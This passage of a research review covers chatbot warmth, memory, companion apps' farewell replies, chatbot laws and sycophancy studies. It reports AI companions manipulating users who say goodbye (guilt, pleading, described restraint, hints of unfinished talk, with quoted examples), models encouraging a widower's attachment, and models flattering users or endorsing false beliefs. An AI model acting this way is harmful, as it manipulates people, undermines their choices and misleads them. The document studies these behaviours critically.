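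It isn't obvious why discussing British politics with a chatbot would improve anyone's emotional health. Perhaps everyone benefited from a daily routine with a little pay, but dwelling on personal problems did just enough harm to cancel that benefit. Or perhaps people who volunteer for a month of daily sessions would have improved anyway. These explanations are hard to choose between because participants were not randomly assigned between the two studies.

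A month of sympathetic conversation did not make people measurably healthier, but they still came to rely on it. People who discussed emotional topics relied on the chatbot more than those who discussed politics, and the gap grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. Yet they rated their conversations as less helpful, by 4.3 points on average.

People with poorer social health at the start found the chatbots slightly less engaging than others did, but were more interested in using AI for company in future. This is slight evidence that lonely people seek out chatbots for reasons other than enjoying them more. Heavy AI users became more attached than people who rarely used AI. However, the researchers ran 104 tests of whether particular kinds of people responded more strongly to the combination of warmth and emotional topics, and none was significant after correcting for the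 number of tests. The trial therefore doesn't show that warmth is especially risky for the groups that were more attached to chatbots generally.

### Memory

A chatbot with memory can recall, for example, that a user's mother is ill. In the trial, memory had no significant effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the chatbot, or on their health. It did make the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend to them (by 3 points) and AI seem more conscious (by 4.5 points).

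Among people whose chatbot had memory, 84% thought the chatbot was personalised to them, compared with 33% of the rest. Warm chatbots also seemed more personal than cold ones even without memory, so an affectionate tone may give people much of the sense of being known that memory is supposed to provide.

A newer Google DeepMind trial, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), had mostly similar results. The analysis included 992 people who sought relationship advice from a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that received summaries of their earlier conversations, one that had a profile of them based on a long questionnaire, or one that had neither. Average closeness to the chatbot was 4.18 with the summaries, 4.22 with the profile and 4.16 with neither. People in all three groups also reported confiding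 in the chatbot about equally deeply.

In the transcripts, however, the number of personal details people revealed rose over the five days in every group, and it rose faster when the chatbot had memory. This result was exploratory, and the difference in the average number of details (3.34 with memory and 3.04 without) was just short of statistical significance. If the effect is real, memory may lead people to disclose more without noticing.

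After the five days, people in the memory group and the group without personalisation were less comfortable asking other people for advice than before, but those whose chatbot had a profile of them were not. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot with a profile of the user feels like a machine, while one that remembers earlier conversations feels more like a person and can take a person's place. That explanation doesn't account for the decline in the group whose chatbot remembered nothing. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show that the conversations caused the decline.

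Closeness to the chatbot grew from day to day in the five-day DeepMind trial, whereas feeling connected and understood declined from week to week in the UK trial. This difference may be due to the trials' different questions or their different lengths. People may grow closer to a chatbot during the first few days and then become disappointed, in which case a five-day trial would record only the rise. Neither trial tested the effect of two years of shared history.

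### Training on first impressions

After a language model's initial training, companies usually have people compare replies, then train the model to give more replies like the ones they preferred. These raters usually judge a single short exchange, so their ratings resemble those from the first session of the UK trial, when warm chatbots had their largest advantage.

Suppose that making a chatbot warmer also makes its advice less frank, and that users would consider this a loss worth 6 points. On the first day, warmth adds 11 points to engagement, so the warmer chatbot is 5 points ahead overall. After a month, warmth adds only 4 points, so the warmer chatbot is 2 points behind. A company that collected ratings only on the first day would mistakenly train the warmer chatbot.

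Gausen (2025) makes a similar argument in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*. She works at the AI Security Institute, which also took part in the trial, so her view isn't independent. The trial supports only part of the argument, because it measured how ratings change over time and didn't train models on them.

Collecting ratings over a longer period would not fully solve the problem, because warm chatbots were still more engaging after a month and so would still be rated higher, though by less. Measuring whether users intend to come back might be even worse, since moderate warmth increased both their interest in AI companionship and their sadness when conversations ended. To learn whether warmth was good for its users, a company would have to measure something like their health, and the trial found no difference in health.

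Chatbots have nevertheless been getting warmer. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 test prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had GPT-4.1 score the replies from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking behavior. Scores rose by almost a point a year. The typical 2025 model was about as warm as Llama at a dose of +0.28, more than halfway from its normal manner to the dose people found most engaging.

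Training on short-term ratings could explain this trend, but so could deliberate decisions about a product's personality. The scores also came from single replies, and a model may behave differently once a user has become attached. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tested whether models flatter users, encourage a relationship or try to prolong the conversation. Its results are somewhat reassuring on this point, because the six models with the fewest violations in their opening replies ranked in the same order in longer conversations.

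More recent models differ greatly in how they respond to attachment. In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users who became steadily more attached over up to 12 messages. Another copy of the same model scored each chatbot reply from 0 (keeps a boundary) to 3 (actively encourages the attachment). In one conversation, Gemini 3 Flash told a simulated user called Ray, a recently widowed retiree, "You aren't just a session of data to me; you are Ray."

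| Company | Models tested | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.14, 0.26 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 | 0.39, 0.40 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.80, 0.82 |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 Fast, an older Grok Fast | 0.82, 0.99 |

A version of Claude played the users and scored the replies, which might have favored Anthropic's models. But GPT-5.2 ranked the eight models in almost the same order when it scored the same conversations. Its scores differed much less, with the highest average 2.4 times the lowest rather than 7.1 times, so the order is more reliable than the size of the gaps.

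Models from the same company scored much more alike than models from different companies, whatever their size. Singh and colleagues conclude that training choices probably matter more than size. If so, companies can make a model warmer or cooler without making it less capable, as the steering vector did with Llama. The UK trial suggests that users would find a somewhat cooler chatbot less engaging at first, but no less helpful.

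## Companion apps that pressure users who say goodbye

In the UK trial, people felt sadder when a conversation ended if the chatbot was warm than if it was cold. Some companion apps make leaving even harder by answering a goodbye with guilt, pleading or a hint that there is something left to say. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) measured how common such replies are and found that they keep people chatting, though on average for less than a minute and a half longer. The least emotional kind of reply was the most effective.

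### How often people say goodbye

Most users leave without typing a goodbye that a chatbot could respond to. The team searched three sets of conversations for 60 farewell expressions, including "gtg" and "ttyl". At least one appeared in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations on Cleverbot, 11.5% of 20,810 on the well-being app Flourish, and 11.8% of 2,198 from the team's own week-long loneliness experiment. The share across all three sets is 12.8%. The paper later describes it as nearly a quarter of users, which is true only of Cleverbot.

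Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations, and the rate was above 50% in some of the longest. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that the most involved users are the most likely to say they are leaving, which would also make them the easiest to delay. None of these conversations came from the apps that were found to pressure users, so nobody knows how often users of those apps say goodbye.

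### Two hundred goodbyes in each of six apps

To see how commercial apps respond to a goodbye, the researchers had GPT-4o play a user. It exchanged four rounds of casual messages with a companion and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers repeated this 200 times in each of six apps, with a new account or a fresh conversation every time. Two of the researchers read each companion's reply to the farewell and decided whether it was manipulative.

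The share of manipulative replies was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish produced none. The paper's headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the other five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to 31.2%. The abstract of the first version said 43%, and press reports such as Futurism's *Dark Pattern Trap* still use that figure. De Freitas said in Harvard's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) that the 37.4% figure was "much, much larger" than his team had expected.

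The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already? We were just starting to get to know each other!" | 34% |
| Implying that leaving hurts the chatbot | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressing for an answer | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave? I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% |
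| Hinting at something the user will miss | "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% |
| Restraining the user, usually in role-play | "Grabs you by the arm before you can leave" | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carrying on with the previous topic | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic. The most common tactic, a protest such as "Leaving already?", is also the mildest, and plenty of hosts say the same to a guest without meaning to manipulate anyone. The finding doesn't depend on counting these protests as manipulation, because 246 of the 1,000 replies from the five apps used only other tactics.

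Flourish is a less neutral comparison than it looks, because De Freitas has a stake in its maker and the team predicted in advance that it would not manipulate users. Still, its score of zero out of 200 shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them. A score of zero leaves little room for biased judgment, and anyone can repeat the test.

### Does the business model explain it?

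Companies that run companion apps have financial reasons to keep people talking. At the time of the audit, PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai showed advertisements, so longer sessions could bring in more advertising revenue. All the apps except Flourish sold premium features, and people who spend more time with a companion may be more willing to pay for them. Flourish belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose alongside profit.

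The pattern across apps fits this explanation only loosely. Chai had advertisements, but its rate was the lowest of the five and less than half that of Replika, which had no advertisements. The audit covered six apps that differ in many ways, so it can't show how their business models affect the rate.

The study also can't show that anyone designed these replies. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and users write many of the characters on such platforms. A character written to be jealous will probably object when people leave. A model may also have learned such replies from fiction in its training text, or from training that rewarded long conversations. De Freitas and colleagues leave open which of these is responsible and whether the designers know about it.

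The mix of tactics is slight evidence that companies didn't design their chatbots' farewells carefully. In the team's experiments, hinting that there was something left to say kept people in the conversation far longer than pleading did, and annoyed them less. A company that had tested its farewells would presumably use the hint most of the time, but pleading was more common. This doesn't excuse the companies, since they can notice that their chatbots plead and decide whether to stop it, even if they never planned it.

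### An experiment on leaving

In May 2025, 1,161 people chatted with Jessie, the team's own companion, for 15 minutes. A message then told them that the required time was over and that they had to send one of three farewell messages. They knew that after Jessie replied, they could leave or keep chatting for as long as they wanted. Jessie replied with either a neutral goodbye or one of five tactics from the audit (all except ignoring the goodbye), assigned at random. A button for ending the conversation then appeared. Those who stayed could chat for up to ten more minutes and received a small, unannounced bonus for the extra time.

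| Jessie's response | Further messages | Seconds until leaving | Words typed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 2 |
| Hint of something left to say | 3.60 | 98 | 17 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 16 |
| Pressing for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 14 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 11 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 10 |

Every tactic scored higher than the neutral goodbye on all three measures, and with about 200 people in each group, these differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. The paper's claim that manipulative farewells raised engagement "by up to 14×" refers to the number of messages sent after the hint. The increase is so large because people who got a neutral goodbye sent almost none. Time rose about sixfold, and the messages were very short, at roughly five words each.

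The neutral reply wished people "a calm and peaceful day", which leaves nothing to answer. All five tactics leave the conversation open, and three of the five messages contain a question. A friendly reply without pressure, such as "Any plans for tonight?", might also have drawn another message or two. The experiment had no such group, so it shows that these messages delay people's departure but not how much of the delay comes from emotional pressure.

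The hint works much like a television presenter's promise of a surprise after the break, and is hardly an emotional appeal. The most openly emotional message, in which Jessie said she needed the user, kept people only 26 seconds longer than the neutral one.

### Curiosity, anger and politeness

After leaving, participants rated how curious, angry and guilty they had felt when Jessie responded to their farewell, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. As in its loneliness experiments, the team used mediation analysis to estimate how much each feeling contributed to the extra chatting.

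Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hint. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after all five tactics, but not the extra time, which suggests that users sent short, irritated replies. Neither guilt nor enjoyment significantly explained any of these effects. Guilt may not have mattered because participants had met the chatbot only 15 minutes earlier, and few people would feel they owed it anything so soon.

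The team's next experiment, with 1,160 people, gives the best evidence that enjoyment wasn't why people stayed longer after the hint. It compared only the hint and the neutral goodbye. Among people who had chatted for 15 minutes, expected enjoyment was almost the same after both (57 and 58 out of 100), while curiosity was 68 after the hint and 52 after the neutral goodbye.

It is less clear how much of the delay curiosity explains. In that experiment, curiosity accounted for an estimated six or seven extra seconds and about 0.3 extra messages. The hint in the main experiment had added 82 seconds and more than three messages. If the hint's overall effect was about as large in both experiments, the curiosity ratings account for less than a tenth of it. Perhaps the ratings are a poor measure of a passing impulse, or perhaps people tend to answer remarks like "I want to say one more thing" whether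 or not they are very curious.

The conversations suggest that some participants kept chatting out of politeness. The researchers read 250 chats from the main experiment, 50 for each tactic, in which the participant had sent at least one more message. Of these participants, 43% replied politely, 31% carried on out of curiosity and 15% reacted negatively. (One reply could fit several categories.) Some were considerate even after Jessie described grabbing them by the arm, and one suggested talking again after eight that evening. The questionnaire didn't ask about politeness, so the mediation analysis could not have detected it.

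About 75% of these people also repeated that they were leaving. Much of the engagement measured in the experiment therefore consisted of further attempts to leave, which a company that looked only at its message counts would mistake for interest.

Noticing the tactic may partly protect users. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), Harvard VPAL's summary of the research, reports that people who suspected manipulation were less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity.

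### Five minutes or fifteen

The experiment with the hint tested whether these tactics work better on people who already feel close to the chatbot. Half the participants talked to Jessie for five minutes before the farewell, and the other half talked for fifteen. The length of the conversation made no significant difference to how long people stayed, how many messages they sent or how many words they typed.

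This shows that the hint works even when the user has almost no relationship with the chatbot. We can learn little from it about long relationships, because fifteen minutes is hardly more intimate than five. About half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their companion, according to an earlier study by De Freitas that Harvard cites. They might respond to a hint about something left unsaid no more than strangers do, but "I need you" could well affect them much more.

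### What the company risks

De Freitas and colleagues also studied whether such farewells could hurt the companies that use them. They asked 1,137 people to imagine using a companion app made by a fictional company, showed each person one goodbye and one reply from the app, and had them rate what they would do next on scales from 0 to 100.

After a neutral reply, the average intention to stop using the app was 46. It rose to 74 when the chatbot restrained the user, to 70 when it pleaded and to 60 when it pressed for an answer. People were also more inclined to warn others about the app after these replies. Restraint and pleading made them more likely to think the company deserved to be sued, though the averages stayed below 40.

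The hint had no significant effect on any of these ratings, although people saw it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. The reply "You're leaving already?" only slightly increased the belief that the company should be liable. So customers may punish a company whose chatbot begs, but not one whose chatbot uses the hint, the tactic that delays them most. Market pressure alone would then remove the crudest farewells but leave the most effective one in use.

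These participants were reacting to two lines of text from a fictional product, and most regular users of a companion would probably be more forgiving than someone using it for the first time. But some participants in the main experiment complained unprompted on Reddit, where they called Jessie's farewell "clingy" and "possessive".

### How much an extra minute matters

Even the most effective tactic adds little time. The average delay is about 40 seconds per manipulative reply, weighting the five tactics by how often they appeared in the audit. If 37% of goodbyes get such a reply and 12% of conversations contain a goodbye, the average conversation becomes about two seconds longer, which can't displace much time with other people.

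Real users may react more or less strongly than the participants did. The experiment required participants to say goodbye, and some may have thought that answering Jessie was part of a paid task. Someone at home who wants to go to bed can close the app without reading the reply. But participants met Jessie only once, had no attachment to her and were not trying to break a habit. A person who gets a pleading message every night for a year may learn to ignore it or start putting off sleep to avoid the guilt.

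The time lost may also be the wrong thing to measure. The woman who deleted her companion after her exam doubted her decision because of their farewell conversation, which could have upset her for days even if it lasted only two minutes. The audit and the experiments provide good evidence that companion apps interfere with a choice the user has just made, but they didn't measure loneliness, time with other people or emotional dependence, so they can't show whether this interference makes anyone lonelier.

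### What the law covers

The early laws on companion chatbots mainly require disclosure and crisis procedures. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025) became law in October 2025 and took effect in January 2026. According to Built In, it covers chatbots "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and requires a notice wherever a reasonable person might think they were talking to a human. For users the company knows to be minors, it also requires reminders every three hours and prompts to take a break (AI Law Wiki, 2026). A July 2025 draft analyzed by the California Legislature would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". That wording fits the farewell tactics well, but the final law relies on notices and on procedures for users at risk of suicide.

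New York's first law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, according to AlgeriaTech. It likewise requires a procedure for responding to suicidal users and regular notices that the user is not talking to a human. Neither law stops a chatbot from answering a goodbye with "Please don't leave", as long as the user has been told that it is a machine.

In 2026 both states began to regulate what chatbots may say to minors. California's SB 1119, signed in September, is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025. OpenAI supported it. The law limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires companies to alert parents to a threat of self-harm, according to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. It also requires a yearly assessment of risks to children and an independent audit, according to GovBuddy's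 *SB 1119*.

The provision most relevant to farewells makes companies liable if they don't take reasonable measures against certain outputs. According to the California Senate sponsor's summary, these outputs include emotional manipulation that tends to make children rely on the chatbot and withdraw from the people close to them. That could plausibly cover a companion that tells a 14-year-old it exists solely for them. It probably wouldn't cover one that responds to a goodbye by hinting it has one more thing to say, since a single hint doesn't isolate anyone or create much reliance.

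New York's newer law, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), goes further by banning twelve "unsafe AI companion features". These include suggesting that the chatbot has human emotions, implying that it has a personal relationship with the user, and making emotional appeals. The governor signed the law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies face penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, reports that the bill sponsor's memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness and instil guilt so that young users stay longer.

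Pleading would clearly break this law. Restraint and the line "We were just starting to get to know each other" probably would too. The hint, which delayed people most in the experiment, is the hardest to classify under this law, as under the other state's, because a chatbot can drop one without expressing emotion or claiming a relationship. Another of the twelve bans concerns maximising engagement, but only where this overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails, so it may not cover the hint.

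New York's law also bans many messages that don't pressure users, such as "Sleep well, I enjoyed this", a kind goodbye that respects the user's wish to leave but suggests that the chatbot has feelings. The law covers nearly any chatbot that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", with exceptions for uses such as customer service, so it applies to ChatGPT as well as Replika. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State called an earlier version of this definition far too broad. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, said in LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and banned behavior begins.

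Twelve states had passed some kind of chatbot safety law by July 2026, according to LaCasse. The newer laws give adults less protection than minors. New York's bans apply to all users until the company has checked their age, and a user's own statement of age is not enough. Once the company has confirmed that a user is 18 or over, this law doesn't limit how much its companion can plead with that user to stay, although the experiments that found these tactics effective were all on adults.

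General consumer law might fill part of this gap. De Freitas and colleagues argue that the farewells match the Federal Trade Commission's description of "dark patterns", designs that subvert or impair a consumer's autonomy. The Commission, which enforces US consumer law, announced a review of chatbots in September 2025, but according to The Record it concerns the safety and privacy of children. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under their consumer protection laws for allegedly harming children and deceiving adults. If courts accept that a chatbot's conversation can deceive adults under these laws, companies could become liable for some farewells without any new legislation. It would be easier to show deception when a chatbot says it will suffer if the user leaves, which is false or at least unsupported,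 than when it asks "You're leaving already?"

### Do reminders help?

Supporters of reminders think people are easier to manipulate when they forget they are talking to a machine. Some users seem to need the information, such as those in the Elon University survey who believed that AI cares about them. A reminder might also interrupt a long session and give someone a reason to stop.

But the farewell experiments suggest that knowing a companion is an AI is not enough to protect users from this pressure. The researchers told participants that they would be talking to an AI companion, and many still replied politely when it pressed them to stay. People can also find a chatbot's empathy comforting while knowing that it is simulated. In experiments on chatbots that agree too readily, telling people that the flattery came from an AI didn't weaken its effect either.

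Reminders also come at the wrong time to help users who are saying goodbye. A notice every three hours would never have appeared in the five- and fifteen-minute conversations where the hint worked. A notice at the start of a chat would come too early and would tell most users something they already knew.

Reminders that a companion isn't human could even do harm. People rate the same supportive words as less empathic when they believe an AI wrote them, so a reminder may take away some of the comfort. That might be worthwhile for someone who is neglecting her friends to talk to Replika, but for a man with nobody else to talk to at two in the morning, it may mainly be a reminder that he is alone. Both harms are plausible, but the trials described so far did not vary reminders, so they can't show how often either happens. A trial could randomly assign regular companion users to receive reminders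 or not, and measure loneliness, time with other people and distress as well as minutes of use.

A more direct rule would let the chatbot say goodbye when a user says they are leaving, but not plead, ask a question or hint that there is more to come. It would protect adults as well as children and still let companies make their companions warm. Regulators could check compliance using the method of De Freitas and colleagues, sending each app a few hundred goodbyes and reading the replies.

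## Chatbots that agree too readily: effects on opinions and on making up after a conflict

Sycophancy, or excessive agreement and flattery, is harder to notice than a companion's pleas not to leave, because people who hear that they did nothing wrong have little reason to question it. A woman who has quarrelled with her sister may be less likely to ring and apologise if a chatbot assures her that she was right, even if she never uses it again. The main experiments on this tested general-purpose models, most of them made by OpenAI, rather than companion apps.

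### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often 11 AI models approve of what people say they have done (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*, March 2026). They gave the models 3,027 requests for personal advice that Reddit users or professional columnists had already answered, and reported that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

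This figure is a difference in percentage points, so the relative gap is larger than it sounds. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version with fuller tables, reports approval rates of 39% for humans and between 77% and 94% for the models. The average model therefore approved more than twice as often as humans did.

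These rates leave out the majority of replies, which took no clear side. When every reply is counted, humans clearly approved 12% of the time and clearly disapproved 19% of the time, according to the tables. The models averaged about 25% and 3%. The models therefore approved more often than people did, but they differed more in how rarely they disapproved.

The team also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask readers who was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the writer in all of these posts, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them on average. For example, one writer had left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree in a park without bins, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

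The models cleared 51% of the writers, so people who are at fault can't rely on a chatbot to tell them so. The figure doesn't show whether the models can tell good behavior from bad, because a coin toss would also have cleared about half. Testing that would require adding posts in which readers had sided with the writer.

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the comparison with humans in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter that *Science* published in July 2026. *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes Meng's argument that highly rated online comments may not reflect real social life, where people flatter each other too. Cheng and colleagues accepted in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that no single comparison is perfect. They had compared chatbots with people who had no stake in the dispute because users often expect a chatbot to be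 a neutral outsider, and they got similar results with paid online raters. They don't know how chatbots would compare with people's friends.

Meng has a point, since a friend might well be kinder than a stranger on Reddit. But a friend may also know the sister and have to spend time with them both, which is a reason to encourage them to make up. The objection applies only to the audit, because the experiments that followed compared chatbots with each other.

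The team tested the models between March and August 2025, and companies have since replaced them. Newer models still tend to agree with users. *FIGS* (2026), a test of eight models from September 2026, found sycophancy in 26% of conversations with Grok 4.6, 27% with GPT-6 Astra and 64% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 60 standard messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including some of the leading models as of September 2026. In each message, a user described a decision and said which option they were leaning towards. Every model gave more arguments for that option than against it, and the imbalance had not changed significantly since 2024.

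Anthropic's own audit looks more favorable. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 in the audit, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better, compared with 1.77 for Opus 5. However, the audit measures excessive praise, agreement or contrition that the user did not prompt, so a model could score well and still side with someone who asks whether they were right to shout at their brother.

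### Three experiments on disputes

Cheng and colleagues then tested how agreement affects people. In one of their dilemmas, adapted from a Reddit post, a couple are six weeks into a pregnancy. While at his brother's house for Christmas, the husband quietly tells his parents, then tells his siblings when they become suspicious. The brother's wife, who had a miscarriage three weeks earlier, hears the news from her husband and cries for the rest of Christmas.

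Participants imagined being the man who had shared the news, then read one chatbot reply. In the agreeing version, the chatbot told him that he had handled the situation as cautiously as possible and should not feel guilty. In the disapproving version, it called his actions "poorly thought out" and said he could have told his parents privately at a better time. Participants then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute and rated how right they themselves had been.

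They also rated three statements: that they should apologise, that they should do something to make the situation better, and that they should change certain aspects of themselves so that it would not happen again. Their repair intention is the average of these ratings.

Two of the experiments used imagined disputes like this one. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict, such as leaving a sibling off the guest list for a party, and discussed it with GPT-4o in an eight-round live chat. The researchers instructed the model to treat the participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite, and to stay polite and empathic either way. The table shows how people who got the agreeing chatbot differed from those who got the disapproving one, on scales from 1 to 7.

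| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Repair intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the chatbot's tone | 804 | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
| Imagined dispute, varying the supposed writer | 801 | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

The effects were much smaller when people discussed their own conflicts. This makes sense because people have probably spent far longer thinking about a falling-out with their own sibling than about a stranger's Christmas described in one paragraph. Based on the percentages, average repair intention in the live chat was about 4.9 with the disapproving chatbot and 4.4 with the agreeing one. The average participant still slightly favored making amends, even after eight rounds of agreement.

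Repair intention is the closest measure in this research to willingness to compromise, but they differ. For example, a man can apologise for how he broke the news and still refuse to keep the next announcement quiet. Participants also reported only what they should do, minutes after a single session, and the researchers did not check whether anyone later apologised. Some of the conflicts discussed in the live chat may have ended long ago, with nothing left to repair.

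The messages participants wrote to the other person are closer to real behavior, although nobody sent them. Of those who read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault in their message, compared with 50% of those who read an agreeing one.

One possible reason is that the agreeing chatbot raised the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its messages in the live chat, much less often than the disapproving version did. Cheng told Stanford University (2026) that she worries people will lose the skills to handle difficult social situations. Testing whether they do would require following users for months or years.

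### Did agreement do harm, or did criticism help?

None of the three experiments had a group that received no advice. The half-point gap in the live chat could therefore mean that agreement made people less willing to make amends, that criticism made them more willing, or both. People who talked to nobody would have scored 4.9 for repair intention in the first case and 4.4 in the second. Conlon and Schwardmann raise the same objection.

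Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and explain that participants often took "neutral" replies as approval. That is a good reason not to rely on a neutral chatbot, but a group without any chatbot would have avoided the problem.

A later study suggests that criticism may account for much of the gap. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared an agreeing chatbot with a neutral one in a 1,099-person experiment on conflicts, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, a paper that Cheng also worked on. After one conversation, people who had used the agreeing chatbot did not blame the other person significantly more than those who had used the neutral one, and they were no worse at considering that person's perspective. Cheng's team measured different outcomes, though, and someone can see the other side and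 still not want to apologise.

The agreeing version of the chatbot was also more realistic than the critical one. When Cheng and colleagues gave the same conversations to GPT-4o and GPT-5 without special instructions, the models endorsed users' actions at rates much closer to those of the agreeing version. Few people will ever use a chatbot that tells them everything they did was unacceptable. The experiments are therefore better evidence about what people might gain from a more critical chatbot than about what they lose by using an ordinary one.

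More willingness to make amends isn't always an improvement. The imagined disputes came from posts in which readers had blamed the writer, so there was some reason to think the writer should apologise. But for the live chat, the researchers chose conflicts in which either side might have a reasonable case. The disapproving chatbot told everyone they were in the wrong, including those who were not. A woman whose boyfriend sulks whenever she sees her friends, for example, may have nothing to apologise for.

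### Do people prefer to hear that they are right?

Participants in all three experiments rated the agreeing chatbot's replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. In the live chat, they also trusted it 8% to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Cheng and colleagues conclude that companies have little incentive to reduce sycophancy, much as companion apps have little incentive to let people leave. But the other chatbot condemned people's behavior, so the preference for the agreeing one is not surprising.

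In a fairer test, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people describe a personal situation and discuss it briefly with three unlabelled chatbots, one agreeing, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the agreeing one, compared with the third expected by chance. These people were more likely than those who chose another chatbot to say that their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice.

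People don't seem to want ever more agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot, which was already sycophantic, with one they had instructed to make people feel confident about their leanings. Participants rated the second 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. These differences are tiny, but they are the opposite of what Cheng and colleagues' argument would lead us to expect. However, the decisions were mostly about money, and people may want more reassurance about a quarrel than about an investment.

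### A friendly tone and an AI label

Warmth and agreement are easy to confuse because they often go together. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues separated them by writing each reply in both a formal and a friendly style. The friendly but disapproving reply to the man at Christmas opened with "Hey there", said that a friend would be honest with him, told him he had been in the wrong, and ended by saying he would handle things better next time.

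Tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or to their repair intention. A modest influence is still possible, since a friendly style could have strengthened the effect of agreement on repair intention by up to 0.65 points within the margin of error, about half the size of that effect. A friendly paragraph from a stranger also conveys less warmth than months of affection from a companion. Still, the result suggests that making chatbots sound more formal would do little to solve the problem if they kept agreeing.

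Another experiment tested whether the effect depended on who people thought had written the reply. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told half of the participants that a person had written theirs and the other half that an AI had. Those who believed a person had written the reply trusted the writer more and rated the advice more highly, but replies that agreed with the participant influenced both groups about equally.

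This is another reason to doubt that reminding users they are talking to a machine would protect them. The reminder doesn't warn them that the advice is one-sided, and it may suggest the opposite to people who think of computers as impartial. Agreement had a stronger effect on participants who saw their adviser as more objective. In written comments on the live chat, participants described the chatbot as objective or unbiased about as often when it had agreed with everything (7%) as when it had condemned everything (8%). A notice that the chatbot tends to take the user's side might be more useful, but these experiments did not test one.

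### Training for warmth

A warm tone had little effect when the researchers kept the advice the same, but training a model to be warmer may also change its advice. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took real conversations between people and chatbots and rewrote the chatbots' replies in a warmer style, while trying to preserve their content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

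The warmer models' error rate on factual and medical questions was 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", and to nearly 12 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. In the paper's illustration, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat, and a warm model sympathises and tells them they are right.

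When the researchers trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies, these models made about as many errors as the originals or fewer, so training alone did not explain the warm models' extra errors. All but the smallest warm model also did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so most had not simply become less capable. One plausible explanation is that people who are trying to be kind often soften or avoid unwelcome truths, and a model that learns to write like them may pick up that habit along with the tone.

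This fits the UK trial, in which making the chatbot warmer also raised its score on a sycophancy test. It is also compatible with the finding that tone alone made no difference, because a friendly tone may not sway people by itself, but the usual ways of making a chatbot friendlier also seem to make it agree more. The training study used questions with correct answers, though, and measured what models wrote, not how it affected readers, so it can't show how much a warmer model would change someone's view of a family quarrel.

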